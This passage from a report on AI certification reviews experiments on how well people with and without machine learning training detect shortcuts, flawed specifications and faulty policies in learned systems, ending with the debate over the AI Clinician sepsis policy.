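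The biased models give a good idea of how much more a certifier needs to know than a clinician. A clinician who sees a heat map centred on bone can reject that one diagnosis. A certifier should first ask whether the map shows what the model relied on, and then have the developer report the error rate separately for patients over 80. If it is much higher in that group, the model is unsound for those patients, however good its overall score. Clinicians already know that bones thin with age and that this has nothing to do with pneumonia. They also need to know that a network can learn such a shortcut, and that an average over all patients can hide it.

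## Experiments on people with machine learning training

In experiments, experience with neural networks helped people find defects in models, but even practitioners with years of experience tended not to look for a hidden shortcut until someone suggested it. Anyone who has trained networks probably already knows about shortcuts and misleading averages, so the experiments only partly support the idea that this knowledge is enough for certification.

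### Data scientists with an explanation tool

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 23 data scientists examine a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. A literacy test and an interview divided them into 12 experts and 11 novices. Each worked alone and thought aloud, using a notebook that contained the data, the model and explanations from SHAP, a widely used tool. Sessions lasted a little over an hour.

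SHAP divides the credit for one prediction among the inputs:

prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here φ₁ is the contribution of the first input, such as the passenger's age, and so on for all m inputs. A value of −0.86 for age would mean that this passenger's age lowered the model's output by 0.86 compared with the average. It would not be a slope, so it wouldn't show how the output changes with each extra year. One of the experts was unsure whether −0.86 was a slope, even with a SHAP tutorial to hand.

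The participants then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model's outputs. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%, and both groups were about equally confident. With so few people, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Naqvi and colleagues attributed it to working style, because the novices studied every plot while the experts skimmed. The questions tested whether people could read an explanation, which is a level 2 skill, and did not cover whether the model deserved approval.

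The participants' unprompted behaviour is more relevant to a certifier. The experts behaved as a level 3 assessor should. They wanted to know the purpose of the data, formed hypotheses and criticised the setup, and one asked for much more checking of the data before any modelling. Novices moved quickly to the model's predictions and accepted SHAP's explanations of them as true.

Their scepticism was often misdirected, though. Some plots showed signs of bias from the data or the model, and several experts blamed SHAP for them and relied on it less. Only two traced the bias to its source. An assessor who made the same mistake would dismiss evidence against a controller as a fault in the explanation tool. A 2020 study led by Harmanpreet Kaur, who also worked on this one, had already found that data scientists misread such tools.

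### Proving literacy with a test

An authority that required assessors to understand machine learning would need a way to check that they did, and online tests can be unreliable. Naqvi and colleagues screened participants with a validated, objectively scored AI literacy test. Their first call, on Reddit and LinkedIn, brought in 400 high-scoring responses. Interviews showed that most of these respondents knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study.

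The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through university newsletters, industry groups and personal contacts. They also dropped a questionnaire in which people rated their own AI literacy, because almost everyone gave themselves high marks. To form the final groups, they combined the test score with an interview about each person's usual work, and in a few cases they let the interview override the score.

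A declaration of competence or an unsupervised test would therefore prove very little to an approval authority. A supervised test would be better, but a high score on general questions about AI mainly demonstrates level 1. To test for level 3, an authority could give candidates a short safety case with a planted defect, such as test clips cut from the same recordings as the training clips. Candidates would pass if they asked how the developers had divided the recordings between training and testing.

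### Faith in numbers

Some knowledge of an algorithm can make its output more persuasive than it should be. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on an undergraduate AI course with 83 people who had no knowledge of programming or AI. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The same policy, trained by reinforcement learning, controlled all three robots, and they made identical moves. One robot explained its moves in plain English, another announced its moves without giving reasons, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers.

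The numbers were Q-values, the policy's estimates of how useful each available action would be. The policy picks the action with the highest value. Participants did not learn what the numbers meant or which action each belonged to, although the students had recently taken exams on reinforcement learning.

Overall, people ranked the robot that gave reasons highest. The students' odds of giving the numerical robot a better rank were about 2.15 times those of people without an AI background. The students also thought it more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves, while the other group had no clear preference on intelligence. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, the students more so.

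The method may exaggerate this. The robots behaved identically, so nobody had grounds to rank one as more capable than another, but the researchers did not allow ties. Some students may also have recognised the Q-values and reasonably expected them to be useful for finding faults. Even so, a controller that displays its Q-values could mislead an assessor in a similar way. Q-values are the policy's own estimates, and they can be badly wrong in situations that were rare in training. If the reward left out a hazard, a dangerous action can have a high Q-value even when the estimate is accurate.

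### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, planted defects in an image classifier and tested whether practitioners could find them. All 18 participants had machine learning experience, but their computer vision experience ranged from none to more than four years. Each spent an hour with a network that identified ten species of bird, and had to decide whether a company could deploy it. They had heat maps, lists of the features the network used, its error rates, and notes on what an ornithologist would look for.

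The test score revealed one of the planted shortcuts but not another. Every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training picture did, so the network learned to identify the bird by the cactus. Some test pictures of the bird had no cactus, and the resulting errors showed up in the test score. The network also learned to recognise hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, by the water around them. The test pictures of these ducks had water too, so the network classified them correctly and the shortcut did not lower the score.

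Participants found 3.5 defects on average, with full marks for a defect only if they also proposed a suitable remedy. People with computer vision experience generally found more, up to seven. Those without it who found one or none did not know where to start. However, three of the seven most experienced people found fewer than two, because their way of looking for defects did not fit the tool and they did not want to examine the network's features.

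Almost all participants concentrated on visible errors. Balayn and colleagues report that participants did not consider that the model might be using shortcuts to reach correct answers unless the researchers prompted them, although some found one by chance while investigating something else. The network that detects a signal mast instead of a person has this kind of defect.

In the same study, participants with little computer vision experience considered some errors too rare to investigate. More experienced participants pointed out that an error can be rare in the dataset and still be harmful. Functional safety engineers would be unlikely to make the less experienced participants' mistake, because they learn early to consider how severe a failure is as well as how often it occurs. They can apply this to a network without knowing how it works.

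### Effects of a warning

A nudge from a researcher is informal, so its contribution is hard to judge. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made the warning part of the experiment. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend models that identify dog breeds. Some of the models relied on a planted shortcut. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible shortcuts, and varied the explanation participants saw. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

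| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered participants' recommendation for the flawed models from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so participants were undecided but did not reject the models. Participants who saw the influential training images also gave sound models a 3, which suggests that the images raised doubt about models in general rather than helping participants detect flaws. Participants rejected the flawed models only when they had both a warning and the concept test.

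Unlike a heat map, the concept test, known as TCAV, requires the user to choose a concept, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, and supply pictures that contain it. The method then measures how strongly that concept pushes the model towards a given answer. It is good at confirming that a suspected concept affects the model, but the user has to think of the concept first.

The medians combine people who had trained a model with those who had not, so they can't be used to estimate how much that experience helped. They do show that a group in which half the people had trained a model failed to reject flawed models when it had no warning.

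Adebayo and colleagues also examined the explanations without human participants, using networks that estimate a child's developmental stage from a hand X-ray. They pasted a hospital tag onto all the training images of one age group, so that the network could learn to rely on this shortcut instead of the bones. To confirm that it had, they added the tag to other images and counted how often the network switched its answer to that age group. They classed a network as relying on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% for every shortcut they tried.

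Heat maps highlighted the tag on images that contained it, but often did so even when the network ignored it. On images without a tag, they showed little sign of a problem. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead, none of the heat-map methods detected it reliably, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

Switching the tag on and off is therefore a better test than looking at heat maps, and only the person running it needs level 4. A radiologist knows that X-rays carry hospital tags and that a tag has nothing to do with a child's bones. Someone at level 3 would realise that the network might have learned to use the tag anyway and ask the developer to run the test. For the driverless train, the developer could edit the mast out of pictures of people on the track and measure how many detections disappear.

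*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion about explanations, arguing that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Its measure evaluates the explanation methods themselves. A good score would mean that an explanation contains useful information, but an assessor who looks at it could still miss the shortcut.

### Guessing where a model fails

Assessors also have to interpret known errors. A developer might report that most of a detector's misses occur in low sun. Several algorithms now search test results for such patterns by grouping similar images on which a model does badly. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from these groups.

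In one study, researchers recruited 15 computer science students who had taken a graduate-level course in machine learning or had practical experience with it. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs containing an everyday object, such as a train or a giraffe, that a network often failed to detect. For each group, the students described where they thought the network did badly, for example on "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted the description and measured the network's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these photographs than on photographs of the object in general.

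Of the 136 descriptions with enough photographs to check, 51% were correct. The figure was 35% when students saw randomly chosen errors, and 49% and 73% with the two grouping algorithms. Only the 73% figure was significantly higher than the figure for random errors.

Two further results give assessors reason for caution. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all descriptions based on the algorithms' groups, so a description that fitted well was no more likely to be correct. When three students saw the same group from one of the algorithms, all three gave the same description in only 25% of cases.

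The pass mark was arbitrary. A railway would take it seriously if a detector were 10 points less accurate for crouching people than for standing ones, but under Johnson and colleagues' rule, a student who predicted this would have guessed wrong. All the participants had machine learning training, so the study cannot show whether that training helped them. It does show that such training doesn't make a guess about a model's weakness reliable. Anyone who suspects that a detector fails in low sun should have the developer test it on new low-sun recordings, which a rail engineer can request as easily as a machine learning specialist can.

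### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

These studies either compared people who already differed in machine learning training or tested a single group, and none of them provided training. People who choose to study AI may differ from others in many ways. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to training can measure its effect.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, come close to this. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course, which covered what large language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group the original recommendations and gave the other a version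 with errors inserted into three of the six.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Wrong advice still misled physicians who had taken the course. But both groups had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more.

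The averages also mix cases with and without errors in the advice. If the physicians who received flawed advice did as well as the others on their three error-free cases, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). Some of those correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who hadn't seen the advice, rather than from good judgement, because consulting ChatGPT was optional. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants did so.

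Other recent work has the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 physicians, but all of them had AI training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (July 2026) reports a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI and then worked through cases with a chatbot. The students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence. Students at that stage have seen few patients, so they may have lacked the medical knowledge to check the advice, however good the lecture was.

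Chiang and Yin tested short lessons on machine learning in 2022, but their participants were lay people, and they studied how much people rely on a model's predictions rather than whether people would approve the model.

### The evidence at each level of literacy

| Level | Closest evidence | Apparently untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowing the terms | Physicians with a 20-hour course still did worse with wrong advice (Qazi and colleagues) | Whether assessors who know the terms make better decisions about a controller than those who don't |
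| 2. Reading the evidence | Novice and expert data scientists answered most questions about explanations correctly (Naqvi and colleagues) | Whether people can read a controller's test report, including how much certainty the number of tests allows |
| 3. Questioning the evidence | A warning helped people reject flawed models, but only with a concept test (Adebayo and colleagues); practitioners considered hidden shortcuts after a nudge (Balayn and colleagues) | Whether teaching can get people to ask such questions themselves |
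| 4. Building the system | Practitioners with more computer vision experience usually found more defects, with striking exceptions (Balayn and colleagues) | Whether people at level 4 judge a safety case better than people at level 3 |

The most useful evidence is about the step to level 3. People who could build networks often failed to ask about shortcuts, but they did better once someone else raised the possibility. An assessor could therefore get part of the benefit of level 3 from a checklist written by specialists. It could include questions such as "What else do all the pictures of people have in common?" and "Has the developer tested the network with that feature removed?"

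A checklist covers only the defects its writers thought of. In the dog-breed experiment, a warning about the right kind of problem wasn't enough without a suitable way to check for it. An assessor who works through a list also has to recognise an evasive answer. If the developer replies to the question about common features with convincing heat maps, someone who has only the list may accept them as an answer.

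### Students, short courses and professional assessors

A fair objection is that almost none of these people were professional assessors. The data scientists in the SHAP study were 25 years old on average, and two other studies used students. Participants had about an hour to examine a model and would never be held responsible for it. A technical service can spend months assessing a driving system, demand documents from the manufacturer and consult colleagues.

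Applying the percentages to real assessments would therefore be a mistake. But more time helps only if the assessor knows how to use it. The practitioners who missed the water behind the mergansers had the relevant heat maps but focused on other things. An assessor who doesn't suspect the signal mast after an hour may well not suspect it after six months, unless a colleague does.

Professional assessors probably know less about neural networks than computer science students do, but they have a safety engineer's habit of distrusting good results. The experiments do not show how far that habit makes up for knowing less, because none of them included functional safety engineers as a group.

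The objection to short courses is weaker, because an authority training its existing assessors in neural networks would probably use something like a 20-hour course. The comparison fails because the tasks differ. Physicians had to notice an error in each flawed recommendation under time pressure. An assessor has to remember once per assessment to ask how the developers separated the test data from the training data, and can look the question up. That should be easier to teach, though nobody seems to have measured it.

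Researchers could feasibly test whether training helps assessors find defects by randomly assigning them to a course on leakage, shortcuts and distribution shift or to no course, then giving everyone the same safety case with a planted defect. If the course raised the share who found the defect from 50% to 70%, a trial with about 90 assessors in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few countries have that many people assessing learned controllers, so researchers could recruit across several countries or reduce the number they need by giving each assessor several short safety cases with different defects.

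## Experiments on judging whether a control policy is safe

A control policy determines what a system does in every situation it meets, so anyone judging whether it is safe must consider long sequences of actions, including many that no test has produced. Judging a policy is closer to certifying a controller than checking a diagnosis or an image label is. In experiments with simple games, most people judged policies badly, and those trained in the relevant notation did only slightly better. The experiments compared people by their familiarity with formal logic or computing, or by the review procedure they followed, but none measured deep-learning literacy.

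### Reading a specification

Nobody can work out a neural network's policy by reading its parameters, so some researchers propose a formal specification, a set of rules in mathematical logic that limits what the system may do. Software can check whether the system obeys the rules, a step engineers call verification. Someone must still decide whether the rules are the right ones. This step is called validation, and it depends on knowing what the system is for.

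A common language for such rules is signal temporal logic (STL). In STL, G means that a condition must hold at every moment of a time interval, and F means that it must hold at least once. Take an invented specification for a game in which a blue player must fetch a flag and carry it home without coming too close to red players, who stand still:

F[0,15](at the flag) ∧ F[16,30](at home) ∧ G[0,15](clear of red)

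In words, blue must be at the flag at some point in the first 15 steps, be at home at some point in steps 16 to 30, and stay clear of red for the first 15 steps. Blue could obey these rules and still lose by walking past a red player on the way home, because no rule keeps it away from red after step 15. A run that obeys the rules and wins is also easy to picture. Extending the last rule to all 30 steps fixes the specification, but no run could satisfy the fixed version if a red player stood beside the flag.

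### The MIT Lincoln Laboratory experiment

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave 62 adults this kind of task. They recruited participants from a pool of public volunteers and by writing to formal methods groups. Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify and check systems. After a tutorial with practice questions, each person saw 30 specifications, each paired with a starting position in a game of capture the flag, and decided whether every permitted run would win, some permitted run would lose, or no run could satisfy the specification.

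Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them unread would expect to score 50%.

Participants tended to err towards approval. They usually judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking after finding one winning plan. In the invented example, someone who pictures blue taking a clear route home would stop there and approve the specification.

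Familiarity with formal methods had a rank correlation of 0.279 with the score, so it accounts for roughly 8% (0.279 squared) of the variation in people's ranking. The trained participants were very confident, and about equally so whether right or wrong. Untrained participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. An authority therefore shouldn't treat an assessor's confidence as evidence, although a group of 13 gives only a rough picture of trained people.

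Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the difficulty. Siu and colleagues quote a published specification, inferred from data, that shows why translating formulas into English may not help much. In English, if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v must stay at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490; otherwise y must fall below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. Even with this exact translation, the reader still has to work out whether every movement the specification permits is safe.

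Experts also make mistakes in the easier task of judging whether one given run satisfies a specification, which doesn't require them to consider other runs. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, included this task in a study of a related logic and found that researchers in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to those of learners. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did better than in the flag game but again had more trouble recognising mismatches than matches.

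A tendency to approve could go unnoticed in practice. If one in ten specifications submitted to an authority is unsafe, an assessor who approves everything will be right 90% of the time but catch none of the unsafe ones. An authority that tests its assessors should therefore record separately how many unsafe cases they reject and how many safe cases they approve.

### Asking people to show their working

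The same laboratory then tried to improve people's judgement by having them produce examples. For *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) recruited 55 people, mostly from the general public. They used a simpler game, in which the blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would get about 50% right.

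Two of the three groups had to draw runs before answering. They drew three winning runs that satisfied the specification to approve it, or one losing run that satisfied it to reject it. For one of these groups, software checked whether each run satisfied the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the specification only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
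| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but with about 15 people per group in the analysis, the experiment would more likely than not have missed a true improvement of ten percentage points. It shows that drawing runs does not greatly improve accuracy, though it may still help a little.

The rules for approval may have weakened the exercise, because one losing run proves that a specification is invalid, but three winning runs don't show whether the other permitted runs win. Participants who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it than those who correctly rejected one. Many of them had evidently understood the specification well enough to find permitted runs but had not looked hard enough for a losing one.

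Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so they did not replicate the approval bias. They used different specifications and two answer options instead of three, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it leaves the size of the bias uncertain.

One participant imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, and asked whether the specification would allow it. This is a good habit for a certifier and requires no knowledge of neural networks. Hurley and colleagues propose training people to look for such cases. They also propose testing whether people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, do better than logicians.

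They also propose having software search for runs that barely satisfy the specification and show them to a human. The search uses a satisfaction margin, which *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes as a measure of how close a run came to breaking the rules. If blue must stay at least two squares from red, and d(t) is its distance at step t, the margin is the smallest value of d(t) − 2 over the period the rule covers. A margin at or just above zero means the run barely satisfied the rule.

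This would help find a rule with the wrong threshold, but could miss one that covers the wrong period. In the invented specification, the margin for the rule about red players depends only on the first 15 steps, so a run in which blue passes a red player at step 20 can have as large a margin as a safe one. Someone would have to ask about the journey home to find that run.

### Predicting what a policy will do

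A less demanding test is to predict a policy's next actions. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, showed 231 online participants four short videos of a simulated car on a three-lane motorway and asked them to predict after each one what the car would do next. Participants then repeated the task with a description of the car's policy in one of four formats containing the same information: a decision tree, plain text, simplified text or computer code.

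The main score combined accuracy with confidence:

score = Σ cₐδₐ − Σ c_bδ_b

Each sum covers the four questions, where "a" marks answers given after seeing the explanation and "b" marks those given before. δ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score by as much as an equally confident correct answer raises it. This is also a sensible way to score a future assessor.

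In the regression, participants with the tree got over one more of the four predictions right than those with either kind of text. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. Their ratings were a poor guide to benefit, as were those of the intensive-care doctors, who rated explanations as useful whether or not they had looked at them much.

The best format depended on people's computing experience. Those with little experience gained more from simplified text, relative to the tree and the code, than those with more. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that developers shouldn't choose a safety case's format by testing it on their own engineers, because a physician or signalling engineer may need the same content in another form.

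The policy in this experiment was a small decision tree that a person had specified, with at most three questions before each action, so the explanation was complete and exact. A tree built to imitate an ordinary neural network is only an approximation, so a reader who correctly predicts what the tree would do could still be wrong about the network. Developers can avoid this by training a special kind of network that converts into a tree, but the policy must then be simple enough for people to read.

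Predicting an action is also different from knowing whether it is safe. Before the task, half of the participants watched a one-minute video in which the car crashed, and the other half watched it reach the finish. The policy was the same in both videos. The crash lowered people's opinion of the system but did not significantly affect how well they used the explanation. Tambwekar and Gombolay noted in an earlier version of the paper (2023) that people watching a simulation may not appreciate the consequences of working with a self-driving car.

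Teaching people with examples of wrong behaviour has not yet produced a clear benefit. For the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025, posted online in August 2026), Narayan taught 39 people how two simulated robots trade off factors such as distance and mud. All participants watched correct demonstrations and then did exercises. One group predicted the robot's path, a second also explained its prediction, and a third criticised and corrected a wrong path. Most of the wrong paths came from common mistakes in an earlier study.

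The thesis reports that these methods seemed to help people remember the policy. The group that only made predictions did slightly worse a day or so later, while the other two improved. But none of the six hypotheses had statistical support, and only 30 people returned for the second test, eight of them from the group that explained its predictions. In the final tests, participants also had to predict the path the robot would take. An assessor needs to spot a dangerous path among plausible ones. Practice on wrong paths might help more with that task, but Narayan did not test this.

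### Reviewing an agent decision by decision

The most encouraging result comes from a change in procedure. In *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed to discuss training exercises, for people who assess AI agents. A facilitator explains the domain and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the facilitator sets out what was supposed to happen, and the assessor records what happened, why, and what can be learned from it. At the end, the assessor draws conclusions from all the decisions together.

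In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the procedure on an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play a version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The participants, who knew this kind of game, could all study the game and a full explanation of the agent's reasoning, but only some followed the review procedure. Those who did were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. They also located faults more precisely, which matters because false alarms can make it impossible to estimate a low failure rate.

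Khanna and colleagues distinguish a failure, which is a visibly poor decision, from a fault, which is the faulty reasoning behind it. In their game, troops called banelings beat marines, so an agent that buys marines to fight banelings has made a poor decision. If the agent's explanation shows that it predicted that the marines would win, a domain expert has found a probable defect in the model and can look for the same mistake in games the agent happened to win.

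This was possible because the agent planned ahead with a model of the game, and its explanation showed the futures it had considered. In earlier interviews and observations, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) found that reviewers used such explanations to show that the agent's predictions were false. The reviewers also reported that the procedure helped them organise their thoughts. A network that turns camera images directly into braking commands produces no predicted future to check. Its developers could add one, but assessors would then need evidence that the controller used it.

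The experiment compared the whole procedure with no procedure, so it doesn't show which step produced the effect. It was plausibly the step of stating what should happen before looking at what did, because this gives the reviewer a standard that the agent's behaviour cannot influence. For a driverless train, the facilitator could be a rail engineer who writes down where the train should begin to brake before anyone plays the recording. An employee of the developer would be a poor choice, because they could use the same step to present the controller's usual behaviour as the requirement.

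The procedure also takes time for every decision. A game in this experiment had at most 40 decision points, whereas a controller that acts ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Someone has to choose which decisions to review, and even a careful review will find little if they choose badly. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues worked on visual tools to extend the procedure to more complex environments, again for users who know the domain but have no expertise in AI.

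### If experts reject their own solutions

Professionals might also err towards rejection. Suppose air traffic controllers resolve simulated conflicts between aircraft, and later see the same conflicts disguised, with solutions presented as a machine's. Some of these solutions are the controllers' own from earlier, and they reject a few of those.

Controllers may have rejected some of their own earlier solutions because they distrust machines. Or they may not always resolve the same conflict in the same way, and would have rejected those solutions whoever had proposed them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to tell some controllers that the solutions came from a machine and tell others that the same solutions came from a human.

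How often experts reject their own past decisions matters to an authority that uses expert agreement as a measure of safety. If they reject a tenth of those decisions, a learned controller that they reject a tenth of the time may be no worse than they are. An authority could compare rejection rates for human drivers and the controller by mixing recordings of good human drivers with recordings of the controller and hiding which is which. Adding recordings with known dangerous errors would also show how often reviewers approve dangerous driving. Neither check requires reviewers to know anything about deep learning, but whoever prepares the recordings must remove clues such as a machine's unusually smooth steering.

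### What human verdicts cost and miss

Wan and colleagues surveyed about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, including human judgement, written rules, trained models, and signals from the policy itself. Human judgements best reflect what the task is meant to achieve, because a person can object to something no rule covers. But they are expensive, so developers can collect relatively few of them, and they can be subjective or inconsistent. Cheaper methods can be applied to far more behaviour but give weaker evidence that the robot did what people wanted.

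Developers often have people judge some of the runs, then use those verdicts to train a model that judges the rest. An assessor who reads that "human-rated" success was 98% should ask two level 3 questions: how many runs people watched, and how closely those runs resemble the ones the model judged.

Certification requires judging a policy against a fixed requirement. In one method described by Wan and colleagues, people instead compare two robots' attempts without knowing which policy produced which, and their judgments are used to rank the policies. This makes the task easier for the judges, but even the top-ranked policy may be unsafe.

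A newer problem arises when people judge a policy from AI-generated video. Some developers test policies inside a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action, and then ask people whether the robot succeeded. Wan and colleagues warn that the generated video can show success where the real robot would have failed. A person who judges such a video correctly will then misjudge the policy. A robotics engineer might notice an object that moves impossibly but miss a grip that holds slightly too well. Only a comparison with real attempts can show how often the video is wrong, and a domain expert without deep-learning literacy may not know to ask for one.

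### From small games to real assessments

These results can't predict how often a professional assessor would approve an unsafe controller. Most participants in the specification experiments were members of the public, and they had only minutes for each question. A technical service has months, can use software to check specifications, and can ask the developer what a rule is for. Hurley and colleagues' participants worked for longer without a significant gain, but the increase was only from 20 minutes to 40, far less than weeks of review with colleagues.

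Real tasks are also much larger than the flag game, which had a few stationary opponents and an objectively correct answer to every question. Driving on a street involves moving people, rain and badly parked vans, and experts may disagree about what counts as safe. If people struggle to consider every permitted run on a small grid, they will not be able to do so for a car without help.

Accountability could make assessors more or less thorough. An assessor who might have to explain a death to a court has a strong reason to look for an unsafe run, while one whose employer depends on a manufacturer's fees has a reason to stop after finding a safe one. Participants in both specification experiments faced neither pressure. They earned more for correct answers but lost nothing if they approved something dangerous.

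The experiments also told participants exactly what counted as losing the game, which is the kind of knowledge a domain expert is supposed to contribute. Nobody had to work out that a crouching person matters as much as a standing one, or that an unnecessary emergency stop can injure passengers. A rail engineer may be no better than anyone else at tracing what a formula permits, but may still be the only person who notices that a hazard is missing from it.

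## Cases in which one kind of expertise was not enough

Case reports, unlike most of the experiments, involve professionals judging systems they might really use. In the best-documented cases, competent people judged a learned system favourably or put it into use, and others with different knowledge found a serious flaw.

### A learned treatment policy for sepsis

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained it by reinforcement learning on hospital records. Every four hours it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and picks one of 25 dose combinations. The training reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The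 policy is a table, not a neural network, but a network trained on the same records would have the same problems.

Intensive-care doctors and machine learning researchers built and evaluated the policy together. They reported that its estimated value was reliably higher than that of the treatment doctors had actually given, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had matched its recommendations. Both results are weaker evidence than they look, though a doctor could easily conclude from them that the policy would save lives.

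No patient had received treatment under the policy, so the researchers had to estimate its value from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. They used importance sampling, which in its basic form gives each patient a weight:

w = [π_AI(a₁|s₁) / π_doc(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_AI(a_T|s_T) / π_doc(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing dose a in state s, and T is the number of decisions during the stay. If the learned policy always picks the same dose in a given state, one disagreement with the doctors reduces a patient's weight to zero and removes that patient from the estimate. Suppose the doctors match the policy 70% of the time, independently at each step. They would match it throughout 24% of four-step stays, but only 1% of 13-step stays. The estimate would then depend on a few patients, most of whom left intensive care quickly.

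Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this effect for a similar policy learned from the same hospital database. Only about 25 of the 3,855 test patients counted towards the estimate, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. One version of the method ranked no treatment above every other policy because it counted only patients whom doctors had left untreated, and those patients were less ill to begin with.

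The comparison of mortality has a similar flaw. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but the curve was similar for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap even when the recommendations are worthless.

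Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, also co-wrote this critique, which appeared five months before the AI Clinician paper. The team therefore had the relevant knowledge, and the doctors most likely to be misled were those who read the paper.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the published results, giving no drugs usually scored higher than what the doctors had done. Anyone who has treated sepsis would find this absurd, but explaining it takes knowledge of importance sampling. They also built their own version of the policy and showed a case in which it left a patient's low blood pressure untreated for hours.

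Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the system was a proof of concept, nowhere near ready for use on patients. They objected that the critics had used a much smaller group of patients, a different model and a single hand-picked example. These objections greatly weaken the evidence from the critics' rebuilt version. They accepted that the estimate for giving no drugs depends on the healthiest patients, but denied that the learned policy benefited from the same bias, since it gives more vasopressors than the doctors did.

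*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) used the original code, which avoided the dispute over rebuilt versions. Three machine learning researchers and a physician used the learned model to predict what would happen to real patients under its policy, then compared the predictions with the patients' medical records. They chose cases where the policy was unusually aggressive or the predicted outcome was surprisingly good.

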